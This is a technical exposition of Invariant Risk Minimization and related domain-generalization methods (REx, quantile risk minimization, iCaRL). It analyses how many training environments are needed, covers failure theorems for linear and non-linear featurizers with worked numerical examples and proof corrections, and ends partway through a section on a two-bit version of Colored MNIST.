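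Neither count is a limit on what can be learned from the data. Under closely related linear models, a method by Wang and colleagues needs only two environments, and one by Chen and colleagues needs a number that grows logarithmically with d_e.

### The threshold in a simulation

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on the simulated data mentioned earlier, with d_c = 3 and d_e = 6 (71.9% accuracy from the invariant features, 99.8% from the environmental ones). They trained IRM five times for each number of environments, keeping the invariant parameters fixed and drawing new environmental means for each run from the same Gaussian distribution. They then tested each predictor on new environments from that distribution, and again with the environmental means negated.

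With six or fewer environments, IRM performed much like ERM, doing well on the new environments but failing badly when the correlation was reversed. With more than six, it did far better on the reversed data and came close to the optimal invariant predictor.

The results agree well with the theorem, but training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned. The researchers looked for a single setting that worked reasonably well in all five runs. Finding one would be hard on a real dataset, because the collapsed runs have higher training accuracy, so training accuracy can't be used to choose the setting. The theorem describes the global minimum of the objective, and the optimizer may not reach it even with enough environments.

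IRM occasionally found the invariant solution with only six environments, even though a feasible predictor with a lower loss exists. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that at E = d_e this better predictor is a single point, like the second crossing of the two circles, whereas with fewer environments there is a whole subspace of them, which is harder for an optimizer to miss. IRM's success in these runs is unreliable because it depends on the optimizer failing to find the lower-loss predictor.

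### What "diverse" environments have to be

Statements of IRM's guarantee often give a general condition instead of the number of environments required. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026), a survey of causal methods, states that any solution of the IRM problem recovers the causal features given "sufficient environment diversity". It also lists the number of environments IRM needs as an open problem and calls Arjovsky and colleagues' bounds loose. Its four simulations do not run IRM, so they don't test the condition.

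In the linear Gaussian model with equal variances, weights u on the background satisfy equation (12) only if u·μ_e has the same value in every training environment. IRM uses the background feature if that value is nonzero, because the feature then lowers the loss, but not if it is zero, because the feature is then pure noise and including it only raises the loss. So IRM fails exactly when all the environmental means lie on a common line, plane or hyperplane that does not pass through the origin.

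In the two-country example, that line is z_e1 + z_e2 = 4. A third country at (2, 2) lies on it, so adding that country changes nothing, and the same is true of any other country on the line. The simplest case is the wooden fence from the first section, which is equally common behind cows in every training country. Its coordinate of μ_e is a nonzero constant, so the means always lie on such a hyperplane.

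Fewer than d_e + 1 environments can also be enough. If the means are (3, 0) and (1, 0), only one background feature predicts the label, and two environments are enough to remove it even though d_e = 2. This does not contradict the theorem, because these means are not linearly independent. If the means are identical but the variances differ, equation (12) gives (σ_1² − σ_2²) BBᵀw = 0. The classifier then puts no weight on the background, so two environments are enough, however large d_e is.

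That may be why IRM did well in Arjovsky and colleagues' own synthetic experiments, where it estimated the weights far more accurately than ERM in most set-ups. The experiments used three training environments and ten non-causal features, but the environments differed only in the level of a noise term, so the features never varied in ten separate ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists having too few environments and having environments that don't expose the mechanism as separate reasons for failure. In the linear model they are the same problem, since both leave some predictive direction of the background unchanged.

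Fokoué's main example of IRM at work shows how quickly the number of environments needed grows. A model learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at two hospitals. Hospital A has higher-resolution equipment, and the texture of its images is correlated with disease because high-risk patients more often got the sharper scans. Hospital B has younger patients and no such correlation. According to Fokoué, IRM keeps the anatomical features and drops the resolution.

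Two hospitals would be enough if texture were the only unstable feature. But suppose signs of the patient's age also predict pneumonia, more strongly in hospital B than in hospital A. With variances of 1, let the means for texture and age be (2, 1) in hospital A and (0, 2) in hospital B. The calculation used for the cows now gives texture a weight of 1.6 and age a weight of 3.2. IRM keeps texture, even though it doesn't predict disease in hospital B, because the change in one feature offsets the change in the other. A third hospital would be needed to expose the combination.

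Even then, the third environment has to be different enough for IRMv1 to rule out the background. In the cow example, the exact invariance constraint rules it out whether the third country is at (2, −1) or at (2.1, 2), just off the line. But IRMv1's penalty depends on how far the country is from the line. With the third country at (2, −1), the predictor that uses the background scores worse than the optimal invariant predictor once λ exceeds about 3. With the country at (2.1, 2), λ would have to be in the tens of millions.

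## Solutions that ignore the invariant features, and other penalties that accept them

The predictor that IRM selects in the two-country example uses the animal as well as the background, but the animal contributes very little. Without z_c, the score becomes

score = 4z_e1 + 4z_e2

For a cow in either training country, this score has mean 16 and standard deviation 5.66, so the background-only predictor is right 99.8% of the time. Using the animal as well raises that to 99.9%, while the optimal invariant predictor is right 84.1% of the time. The background-only predictor satisfies the IRM constraint because its best weights are the same in both countries, but it is right only 0.2% of the time in the reversed environment.

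### When the background alone is enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem 5.3. Theorem 5.1 had left open the possibility that the feasible predictor using the background might outperform the optimal invariant predictor by only a tiny margin, and so differ from it very little.

Let s_c = ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. This is the strength of the invariant signal, meaning the mean of the best combination of invariant features divided by its standard deviation. Let s_e = σ_e m be the same ratio for the background feature p·z_e from the proof of Theorem 5.1. Suppose that E ≤ d_e and that the environmental means are linearly independent. Then some feasible predictor uses only environmental features and has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where

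- s_e > s_c, and
- 2·s_e·s_c ≥ |β_0|.

The inequality s_e > s_c means the background feature separates cows from camels more cleanly than the animal does. The other inequality concerns the balance of labels and always holds if cows and camels are equally common. With nine cows to every camel, it requires the product s_e·s_c to be at least 1.1. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this requirement effectively trivial.

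The theorem holds without the balance condition. The proof compares the errors on cows and on camels separately, and the condition ensures that both fall. The condition is violated when, for example, s_c = 0.5, s_e = 1 and there are nine cows to every camel. Switching from the animal to the background then raises the error rate on cows from 0.3% to 1.8%, but lowers it on camels from 95.5% to 53.9%, and the overall error rate falls from 9.9% to 7.0%. The overall error rate always falls when s_e > s_c. Adding the right amount of Gaussian noise to the cleaner feature gives a rescaled copy of the other one, so the best classifier on the cleaner feature cannot do worse overall. The same argument covers the logistic loss.

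IRM still prefers the predictor that uses both signals, since its training loss is lower again. What the comparison of s_e and s_c determines is how badly that predictor fails. If labels are equally common and the environmental variances are equal, its accuracy in the reversed environment is

F((s_c² − s_e²)/√(s_c² + s_e²))

This is below 50% exactly when s_e > s_c.

### How strong the false signal is

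Rosenfeld and colleagues found no simple formula for m, so they simulated it. They drew a shared vector b from a standard Gaussian and each environment's mean from a Gaussian centered at b with variance 4 in every direction. They repeated this 20 times for each setting. With σ_e² = 1, the strength s_e closely tracked √(d_e − E).

"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" takes √d_c as the typical strength of the invariant signal, which is roughly right if the entries of μ_c are standard Gaussian and σ_c = 1. The background signal is then stronger until the number of environments, E, reaches about d_e − σ_e² d_c. With 100 environmental features, 10 invariant ones and unit variance, that is about 90 environments.

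Geometry explains the square root. When the variances are equal, s_e is the distance from the origin to the flat surface through all the environmental means, divided by σ_e. In the two-country example, this surface is the line z_e1 + z_e2 = 4, which lies 2.83 from the origin. Each new environment adds a dimension to the surface and usually brings it closer. For means drawn as in the simulation, the expected squared distance is

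(1 + 4/E)(d_e − E + 1)

This is close to d_e − E once E is large, and it falls to 10 at about 91 environments.

The result depends heavily on the shared vector b, even though the variation around it is larger. If b were zero, the factor 1 + 4/E would become 4/E, and the crossover would occur at about 29 environments. A nonzero b is more relevant because ERM relies most on a background that points the same way on average across countries.

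Stopping just past the crossover is not safe either. With 95 environments, s_e² is typically about 6.3 and s_c² is 10. The IRM predictor is then right about 82% of the time in the reversed environment, compared with 99.9% for the optimal invariant predictor.

### Penalizing differences in loss

Several researchers responded to IRM's weaknesses by changing the penalty. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation (REx) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). A predictor that relies on grass will usually have a lower loss where grass is a better guide, so REx pushes the losses in the training environments towards equality. Its simpler version, V-REx, is

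minimize over f: Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ · Var(R¹(f), …, Rᴱ(f))

where the variance is taken across environments. Setting λ to zero gives ERM, and letting it grow forces the losses to be equal.

The name comes from another version, MM-REx, which minimizes the largest weighted sum of the losses, where the weights add up to one but some may be negative. If the losses in two countries are 0.2 and 0.3, weights of −1 and 2 give 0.4, the loss to expect if the change from the first country to the second happened again. If a predictor has equal losses, this extrapolation leaves its loss unchanged. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, close to IRM's 66.9%.

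REx also fails in the two-country example. The predictor that uses the background has the same loss in both countries, so the variance penalty is zero for every λ. Rosenfeld and colleagues generalize this in Corollary E.1, which keeps Theorem 5.1's conditions for failure and also assumes that σ_e² is the same in every environment. The whole distribution of p·z_e given the label is then the same in every environment, so the predictor built from z_c and p·z_e has the same loss in each, and that loss is lower than the optimal invariant predictor's. MM-REx fails too, because every weighted sum it takes of these equal losses is that same loss.

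When the variances differ, p·z_e is a less noisy signal in some environments than in others, and REx penalizes the difference. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra condition to REx's stricter notion of invariance, which requires both the mean and the spread of the label given the representation to be the same across environments.

But REx fails even when the condition does not hold, with a different predictor. If small weights u on the background are added to the optimal invariant predictor, the logistic loss in environment e falls, to first order, in proportion to u·μ_e, while σ_e² matters only to second order. There are at least as many weights as environments, and the means are linearly independent, so some choice of u lowers every loss by exactly the same small amount. The variance penalty then stays at zero and the total loss falls, whatever the values of σ_e².

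That argument guarantees only a small gain. Corollary E.2 gives a large one, for the error rate instead of the logistic loss. Its proof picks a direction with p·μ_e = σ_e m (not σ_e² m), so that the mean of p·z_e is m standard deviations from zero in every environment. Using the sign of p·z_e as the prediction gives an error rate of F(−m) everywhere. This beats the optimal invariant predictor if

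m > s_c + |β_0|/(2s_c)

which makes the new predictor more accurate even on the commoner label.

Suppose the background variance in the example's second country is 4 instead of 1. The new direction has m = 1.57, so a predictor that ignores the animal is right 94.2% of the time in both countries, and 5.8% of the time after a reversal. IRM would reject this feature, because its best weight is 3.14 in the first country and 1.57 in the second. REx applied to the error rate accepts it. But in practice people train on smooth losses such as the logistic loss, which would differ between the countries for this predictor.

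If the variances are equal, REx fails and succeeds in the same cases as IRM. The loss then varies between environments only through u·μ_e, so the losses are equal only if u·μ_e is the same in every environment. The IRM constraint requires the same condition. In the limit of large λ, REx therefore selects the same predictor as IRM and also needs d_e + 1 environments in general position to remove the background.

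### A weaker constraint inherits only the failures

Bellot and van der Schaar, in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020), started from a different objection. In their example, a hidden variable influences both an input and the label, so a predictor that uses the true causal coefficient does badly when the hidden variable changes. Ordinary least squares does better under such changes but worse under interventions on the observed variables.

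Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their linear results to Bellot and van der Schaar's objective. The IRM constraint is strictly stronger than the one behind that objective's penalty, so any predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint also has zero penalty. The predictors built from p·z_e therefore score better under this objective too.

Rosenfeld and colleagues write that all their linear results carry over in this way, but the argument works only for the failure results. Every predictor that IRM allows ignores the background when there are enough environments, but a weaker constraint also allows other predictors, and these may use it.

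### When equal losses do identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues also proved that, in a linear regression model, a predictor with the same mean squared error in every training environment has the true causal coefficients, provided the environments include three different interventions on each input variable. Each intervention must fix the variable at a constant value.

To see why, suppose some coefficients are wrong, and let X_j be the furthest downstream of the variables they multiply. Fixing X_j at the value x leaves the other wrongly weighted variables unchanged, so the mean squared error is a quadratic function of x whose leading coefficient is the square of the error in X_j's coefficient. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so three different values of x can all give the same loss only if that error is zero.

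Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, found weaker conditions. Their method minimizes a high quantile of the estimated distribution of losses across environments. As the quantile approaches 100%, it finds the predictor with the lowest loss among those whose losses are all equal, as V-REx does when λ grows without limit. Let δ be the vector of errors in the coefficients (true minus estimated) and N the noise in the label. The predictor's loss in environment e exceeds that of the causal predictor by

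δᵀ Eₑ[XXᵀ] δ + 2δᵀ Eₑ[N X]

Their Theorem 4.4 assumes that this quantity is equal in all environments and no greater than zero only when δ = 0. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the useful part is their list of cases where the assumption holds. One case requires a baseline environment and, for each effect of the label, another environment where an intervention shifts that effect by a constant. If an effect has no effects of its own, shifting it by z adds δ_j² z² to the loss, so the losses can be equal only if δ_j is zero. The same argument then applies to the effects upstream. The remaining variables need no interventions, only enough variation to tell their influences apart.

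The effects of the label play the part of the environmental features, so this case needs d_e + 1 environments. The negative corollaries apply when there are at most d_e, which is why the two sets of results don't conflict. A cause X₁ with two effects shows both sides:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise, X₃ = Y + noise

Let X₁ and every noise term have variance 1. With a baseline environment and one that shifts X₂, requiring equal losses forces the weight on X₂ to zero but doesn't constrain the weight on X₃. REx then predicts ½X₁ + ½X₃, which has a mean squared error of 0.5 in both environments, compared with 1 for the causal rule. Adding a third environment that shifts X₃ leaves only the causal rule.

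One shift per effect is enough only if the predictor has no constant term. Without X₃, and with X₂ shifted by 2, the predictor ⅔X₁ + ⅓X₂ − ⅓ has an error of 0.67 in both environments, because the constant splits the effect of the shift evenly between them. A second shift of a different size rules this out. Krueger and colleagues' three interventions per variable are enough even with a constant term.

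### When the label's noise changes

All these positive results assume that the causal predictor has the same loss in every environment. The optimal invariant predictor always meets this assumption in the Gaussian classification model, but regression problems often violate it. In the original three-variable example, the correct rule "predict X₁" has losses of 10 and 20 in the two environments. The rule "predict X₂" has a loss of 1 in both, and it is the only linear rule with equal losses. As λ grows, REx therefore approaches this rule, which uses only the effect, X₂, and gives no weight to the cause, X₁.

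Krueger and colleagues show that the outcome depends on which noise term varies. The table gives the predictor each method selects in the three-variable model when both constraints are enforced exactly and one noise variance changes between two environments while the other two stay at 1.

| What varies | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the cause X₁ | ½X₁ + ½X₂ | ½X₁ + ½X₂ |
| Noise in the label Y | X₁ | X₂ |
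| Noise in the effect X₂ | X₁ | X₁ |

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments on Arjovsky and colleagues' synthetic data, REx estimated the weights about as well as IRM when the noise in the effects varied. When the noise in the label varied, REx's mean squared error on the weights of the non-causal variables reached 19.2 in one set-up, against 0.10 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues consider it reasonable to exclude interventions on the label, including interventions on its noise. IRM requires only that the expected label, given its causes, stay the same.

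They also tried subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's loss, but this did not solve the problem. In the three-variable example, that variance is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, so the correct rule's adjusted losses are −10 and −20, which are still unequal.

Methods that minimize the largest loss across environments have a related problem, because the noisiest environment can dominate. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) address it by subtracting from each environment's loss the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve there. The difference, which they call regret, is unaffected by noise that no input can predict. But in the three-variable example, most of the label's noise can be predicted from its effect X₂, so the lowest achievable losses are 0.91 and 0.95. The correct rule's regrets are then 9.1 and 19.0,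 and a penalty on their variance would still favor the effect.

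## Why non-linear features remove the guarantee

The positive results so far assume that the input is a linear function of the features, or that someone has measured the relevant variables directly. Neither is true of photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore end their analysis by letting f, the function that maps features to the input, be any injective function and letting the featurizer be any function.

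The failure in the linear case also occurs with non-linear features. Because f is injective, an unrestricted featurizer can invert it and output z_c and p·z_e, the background feature whose best weight is the same in every training environment. When E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, IRM still selects a predictor that uses the background. The remaining question is whether more environments help, as they do in the linear case.

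In the linear proof, each environment adds an equation that the weights on the background must satisfy, until only zero weights are left. But a non-linear featurizer can treat every point in the space of backgrounds differently, so a finite number of equations doesn't fully constrain it. Theorem 6.1 constructs a predictor that appears invariant in training but relies on the background elsewhere.

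### A featurizer that tests for familiar backgrounds

The construction relies on the fact that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian nearly all lie at about the same distance from the mean. If σ_e² = 1, the squared distance between a sample's background features and their mean is a sum of d_e squared standard Gaussians. This sum averages d_e and is rarely far from it when d_e is large. Nearly all the cows in environment e therefore lie inside a ball around μ_e with a radius slightly above √d_e, and nearly all the camels lie inside a ball of the same radius around −μ_e.

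Let 𝓑 be the union of all these balls over the training environments, each with radius √(ε·d_e) for some ε > 1. The featurizer is

Φ(x) = (z_c, 0) if z_e lies in 𝓑

Φ(x) = (z_c, z_e) otherwise

The classifier gives z_c its usual weights β_c, gives z_e the weights β_ERM, and has the constant term β_0. Here β_ERM minimizes the average training loss when z_e is always available and the other weights stay fixed. (The theorem calls the result the ERM solution, although a network trained with ERM could use a non-linear rule and fit the training data better.)

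When the background of a photograph is familiar, this predictor classifies the photograph by the animal alone. When the background is unfamiliar, it uses both the animal and the background. It therefore relies on the background only where the training data provide the least information about what the background indicates.

### What the theorem claims

Define p = exp(−d_e·min(ε−1, (ε−1)²)/8), and let all the environmental variances be 1. Theorem 6.1 makes four claims about the constructed predictor:

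- Its penalty, the average squared gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, is at most of order p²(c·d_e + M), where c depends only on ε and M is the average of ‖μ_e‖² over the training environments.
- It equals the optimal invariant predictor on at least a fraction 1 − p of the training data and the ERM solution on the rest.
- If the test mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e away from every μ_e and every −μ_e, for some δ > 0, it equals the ERM solution on at least a fraction 1 − q of the test data, where q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(√π·δ).
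- If the test environment also reverses the correlation strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 0.975 − q.

With 100 background features and ε = 2, p is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. This overestimates the exact probability that a sample falls outside its own ball, which is about 1 in 85 million.

The penalty is so small because each gradient is an average of the prediction error times a feature. The background features are set to zero inside the balls, so they add nothing to this average there. Outside the balls, the error is at most 1 and the region has probability at most p, so the gradient is of order p and its square is of order p².

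### A thousand countries are not enough

Suppose there are 1,000 training countries, 100 background features and one invariant feature with μ_c = 1. As in the simulations of signal strength, the countries' means scatter around a shared vector b, where ‖b‖² = 100, with a variance of 4 in every direction. Every feature has a variance of 1 within each country, and cows and camels are equally common. A linear featurizer would need only 101 such countries to drop the background.

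The ERM weights on the background are roughly 0.4b. The balls have a radius of 14.1, while the means of two countries are typically 28 apart. The table gives approximate accuracies for the predictor Rosenfeld and colleagues call "fake" and the two predictors it is made from.

| Environment | Optimal invariant predictor (%) | ERM solution (%) | Fake predictor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training country | 84.1 | over 99.9 | 84.1 |
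| New country | 84.1 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| Training country with its mean negated | 84.1 | under 0.1 | 84.1 |
| New country with its mean negated | 84.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The fake predictor even scores slightly better on the objective than the optimal invariant predictor. Its training loss is lower by about four billionths, because the background helps on the rare samples outside the balls. Its penalty is at most about 10⁻¹³, so it scores better for every λ up to at least 40,000. The gain in loss is proportional to the probability of those samples, and the penalty is proportional to the square of that probability, so larger balls raise this limit by making the samples rarer. Only the exact constraint, which corresponds to an infinite λ, rules out the fake predictor.

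Adding countries helps only if their balls cover the places where new backgrounds fall. In this example, covering half the samples from a new country would take more than 10¹⁶ training countries. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that such coverage would make IRM unnecessary, because ERM, or a method that minimizes the worst training loss, could be expected to do just as well.

That is doubtful for ERM, which also depends on the mix of environments. Suppose a strong background cue points one way in 90% of training countries and the opposite way in the rest, and no other kind of country exists. A cow in a minority country then has a background that indicates a camel nine times out of ten in the pooled data. The best predictor for the pooled data is right 98% of the time in the majority countries but only 46% of the time in the minority. The optimal invariant predictor is right 84.1% of the time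 in every country.

### Both reversed and displaced

The theorem does not cover the case in the third row of the table, where the test mean is exactly the negation of a training mean. That test mean is at the center of one of the balls, so the fake predictor correctly uses the animal alone, and Chen and colleagues' reversed test environments would not expose it. The theorem covers reversed test environments whose means are also far from every training mean and every negated training mean.

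A new country with reversed correlations usually meets both conditions if countries differ enough. With ε = 2 and many features, a typical sample from such a country falls outside a given ball when the variance between countries is more than about half the variance within them.

The claim about the error rate also needs Assumption 1, which says that the ERM weights are reasonably predictive in every training environment:

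β_ERM·μ_e ≥ (1 − γ)·2‖μ_e‖² for some γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1

The left side is the average amount the background adds to a cow's score under the ERM weights. The factor 2‖μ_e‖² is the amount it would add under the best weights for that environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the assumption natural, because people use IRM precisely when they expect ERM to do well in training and fail elsewhere.

Given this assumption, the test mean must be a reversed combination of the training means, −Σ αₑμ_e, with

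Σ αₑ‖μ_e‖² ≥ (‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + |β_0|/2 + σ_ERM)/(1 − γ)

where σ_ERM is the standard deviation of the ERM solution's score within a class. The average score of a cow is then at least two standard deviations below zero, so the ERM solution misclassifies at least 97.7% of cows, and the same holds for camels. The fake predictor differs from it on at most a fraction q of the samples.

Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate that γ is close to zero if the environmental means come from a common Gaussian, but this holds only if the means vary little around their center. In the example with 1,000 countries, the background adds about 40 to a cow's score under the ERM weights, compared with about 1,000 under a typical country's own best weights. There, γ has to be about 0.98. The average training mean with its sign reversed still meets the condition on the test mean, because so many features make the background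 signal very strong.

### Checking the proof

The formula for q comes from Lemma D.2, which bounds the probability that a test sample lands in one of the balls. The proof uses a plane that touches the ball and separates it from the test mean, at a distance of δ√d_e from that mean. The ball lies beyond the plane, so a sample is at least as likely to land beyond the plane as in the ball.

A test sample has variance 1 in the direction of the plane, but the proof uses a variance of d_e. This shrinks the distance from δ√d_e standard deviations to δ. The proof then bounds the Gaussian tail probability F(−δ) by exp(−δ²)/(√π·δ), which is too small. At δ = 2 the formula gives 0.5%, while the true probability is 2.3%. A valid bound is exp(−δ²/2)/(√(2π)·δ).

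The wrong variance weakens the result and the wrong tail bound overstates it. With both corrected, the bound becomes

2E·exp(−d_e·δ²/2)/(√(2π·d_e)·δ)

This is no larger than q whenever d_e is at least 2, so the claim holds in every case of interest.

The correction also makes the theorem much stronger. In the example, the mean of a new reversed country is typically about 23 from the center of the nearest ball, so δ is about 0.89. The published formula then gives q ≈ 580, which is uninformative as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. The corrected bound is below one in a trillion. The nearest center would have to be about 43 away for the published q to fall to 0.1.

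Two smaller gaps are easy to close. The bound on the penalty treats the gradient for the invariant features z_c as exactly zero, but outside the balls the ERM weights are not optimal for each environment, which changes this gradient too. This adds at most p²(‖μ_c‖² + d_c·σ_c²) to the penalty, plus p² for the constant term, so the penalty stays tiny. The claim about the error rate also requires the coefficients αₑ to be non-negative, which the theorem doesn't state. Assumption 1 gives only a lower bound on β_ERM·μ_e, and a negative coefficient would require an upper bound.

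### Other penalties

The same predictor defeats REx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments. Only the claim about the penalty depends on the objective, so the other three claims still hold. The fake predictor matches the optimal invariant predictor on all but a fraction p of the training data, and the optimal invariant predictor has the same error rate in every environment. The fake predictor's error rates can therefore differ between environments by at most p, and their variance is at most p²/4. With p at 4 in a million, this bound is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹². Rosenfeld and colleagues say that similar arguments work for the other objectives they discuss.

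### Existence is not discovery

Theorem 6.1 proves that a bad predictor exists that scores almost as well as any good one, or slightly better than the optimal invariant predictor. It doesn't show that training finds this predictor, or even that it is the global minimum. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) makes a broader claim, that later work demonstrated IRM is "ill-equipped" to generalize in the non-linear setting.

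There is little reason to expect a network to learn this exact featurizer. It would have to recover the latent features and measure their distance from every training mean, which would lower the loss by only four billionths. With any realistic number of samples, the training set would probably contain no example on which the fake predictor and the optimal invariant predictor differ. For the same reason, though, the objective barely constrains what a network does with unfamiliar backgrounds. The outcome depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer, none of which the theorem covers. In their talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues left open whether limiting the complexity of the featurizer would help.

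One objection is that the construction works only if environments barely overlap, because the featurizer in effect memorizes where the training environments lie. In the example, they do barely overlap, with the means of two countries 28 standard deviations apart. If the variance between countries were 0.1 instead of 4, samples from a new reversed country would mostly fall inside the balls, and the fake predictor would classify them by the animal. Balls small enough to exclude these samples would also exclude much of the training data.

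But in higher dimensions, environments hardly overlap even if each feature varies only a little. With 10,000 background features and the same variance of 0.1, choosing ε = 1.1 gives the same p of 4 in a million, and nearly all samples from a new country lie outside any given ball. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how many independent ways real backgrounds vary, which we can't determine by counting pixels.

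Overlap alone is no protection either. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) considers training environments that are very similar. If misleading features allow a low enough training loss, the IRMv1 penalty can stay small in all the training environments but become large in the test environment. This happens because the training environments don't differ enough to reveal the problem, not because of memorization.

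*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that exact solutions of IRM with continuous non-linear featurizers minimize the worst-case risk. The proof assumes, among other things, that every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that this assumption holds. The theorem also does not cover near-solutions such as the fake predictor, whose representation is not exactly invariant. Requiring continuity would not exclude the fake predictor, because a version with a smooth transition at the edge of each ball would work almost as well.

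How gradient descent behaves on IRMv1 is a separate question. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) studies it in a small convolutional network by tracking how closely the filters align with an invariant direction and a misleading one during training. This kind of analysis does not yet cover the construction in Theorem 6.1, because alignment with two fixed directions is much simpler than a test for familiar backgrounds.

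Training can also miss a good solution that the data do identify. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs data in which a hidden combination of a few input coordinates predicts the label in the same way in every environment. Another coordinate is a noisy copy of the label whose strength varies between environments. Two environments are enough to identify this coordinate as spurious, and an exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from a manageable number of samples. But the search takes exponential time, and any fast algorithm would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard. The barrier is conditional on this assumption, which they do not derive from established hardness conjectures.

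### Replies that model the whole input

IRM allows a featurizer to discard information, which lets the fake predictor drop z_e inside the balls. Methods proposed in several replies instead learn a model that generates the whole input from latent features, then predict from the stable features. These methods aim for identifiability, which means that any two models that fit the data perfectly must have the same features, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

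The most direct reply was *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), later published as *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Its method, iCaRL, first fits a variational autoencoder, which encodes inputs as latent variables and reconstructs the inputs from them. The distribution of the latent variables depends on the label and the environment. iCaRL then tests pairs of latent variables and treats two of them as causes of the label if they become more dependent once the label is known. Finally, it trains a predictor on the causes alone. Lu and colleagues prove that, with infinite data and under their assumptions, this predictor generalizes optimally to all environments.

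Those assumptions exclude the model in which Rosenfeld and colleagues prove IRM's failures. They require the k parameters of the latent variables' distribution, at least two for each variable, to change in k independent ways across combinations of label and environment. One of a Gaussian variable's two parameters depends only on its variance, and the variance of z_c never changes, so the model doesn't meet this condition. The test for causes fails too. In the Gaussian model, the animal's features are dependent overall because they all vary with the label, and independent once the label is known, which is the opposite of the pattern iCaRL looks for.

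In a synthetic test, Lu and colleagues passed a cause and an effect of the target through a random neural network to produce a ten-dimensional input. The effect's noise level was 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in the test. The mean squared test error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. But the target has a variance of 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 1. When the transformation was linear, ERM and IRM had no measurable test error, while iCaRL's was 1.01. The experiment shows that iCaRL degrades less than IRM under a non-linear transformation, but not that it finds a useful invariant predictor.

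A result that does suit the Gaussian model appears in *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025). It separates a block of invariant features from n varying ones under an unknown invertible function, using n + 1 environments. Suppose a learned model reproduces the distribution of the inputs for each label in every environment. The function from its latent features to the true ones is the same everywhere, so the corresponding change-of-variables term cancels when one environment's log-density is subtracted from another's. The invariant features cancel as well. Differentiating what is left with respect to a learned invariant feature ĉ gives, for each environment e compared with environment 0,

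∇[log p_e(z_e | y) − log p_0(z_e | y)] · ∂z_e/∂ĉ = 0

where the gradient is taken with respect to z_e. In the Gaussian model with equal variances, that gradient is proportional to μ_e − μ_0. With d_e + 1 environments in general position, there are d_e independent differences, so ∂z_e/∂ĉ must be zero. These are the same vectors and the same count as in the linear proof. In principle, then, non-linearity does not raise the number of environments needed to separate the two kinds of feature. What fails in Theorem 6.1 is the IRM objective.

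However, the argument only works if the learned distribution matches the true one exactly. A model that is wrong only on the rarest hundred-millionth of the data would have almost the same likelihood, yet its features could behave differently on precisely the unfamiliar backgrounds that matter. The identifiability theorem doesn't exclude such a model, for the same reason that Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem doesn't exclude the fake predictor.

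Recovering each varying feature separately takes more environments. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) requires twice as many environments as there are varying features, plus a reference environment. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) recovers the whole causal graph among the latent variables when the noise is additive and Gaussian. The number of environments it needs depends on how many independent ways the derivatives of the latent log-density, up to the third order, change between environments. Ten latent variables that all influence one another require 240 environments. The method also requires every latent variable's distribution to change between environments, but the distribution of z_c does not change.

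*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) identifies causal direction using only a base environment and two others, however many variables there are. Take a cause X₁ and its effect X₂, where X₂ is an invertible function of its own noise for each value of X₁. Between the base environment and either of the others, the derivative of the log-density with respect to X₂ changes by the product of two factors. One depends on the causal mechanism and is the same in every environment, and the other depends only on X₂'s noise. Dividing one change by the other cancels the mechanism factor and leaves a function of X₂'s noise, which is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ is not independent of X₂, so an independence test identifies which variable is the cause.

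Like invariant causal prediction, this result requires data on the causal variables themselves, not pixels. It also requires the distribution of every noise term to shift between environments, but IRM is meant for data in which some features keep the same distribution.

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) addresses displaced test environments directly. It identifies the invariant variable from a single source distribution and as little as one target sample outside the range of the source data. It relies on assumptions about the function that generates the inputs instead of on multiple training environments. Unlike IRM, it needs at least one target sample.

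## Where the practical penalty differs from true invariance

Adding environments fixes the linear failure, and the non-linear failure depends on backgrounds far from the training data. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found another failure, caused by replacing the IRM constraint with the penalty that people use in practice. This failure occurs even in a problem with only four possible inputs and unlimited data, and adding more environments from the same range does not fix it.

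### Colored MNIST in two bits

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no features. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X₁ stands for the digit (0–4 or 5–9) and X₂ for the color:

X₁ = Y, with its sign flipped with probability α

X₂ = Y, with its sign flipped with probability β_e

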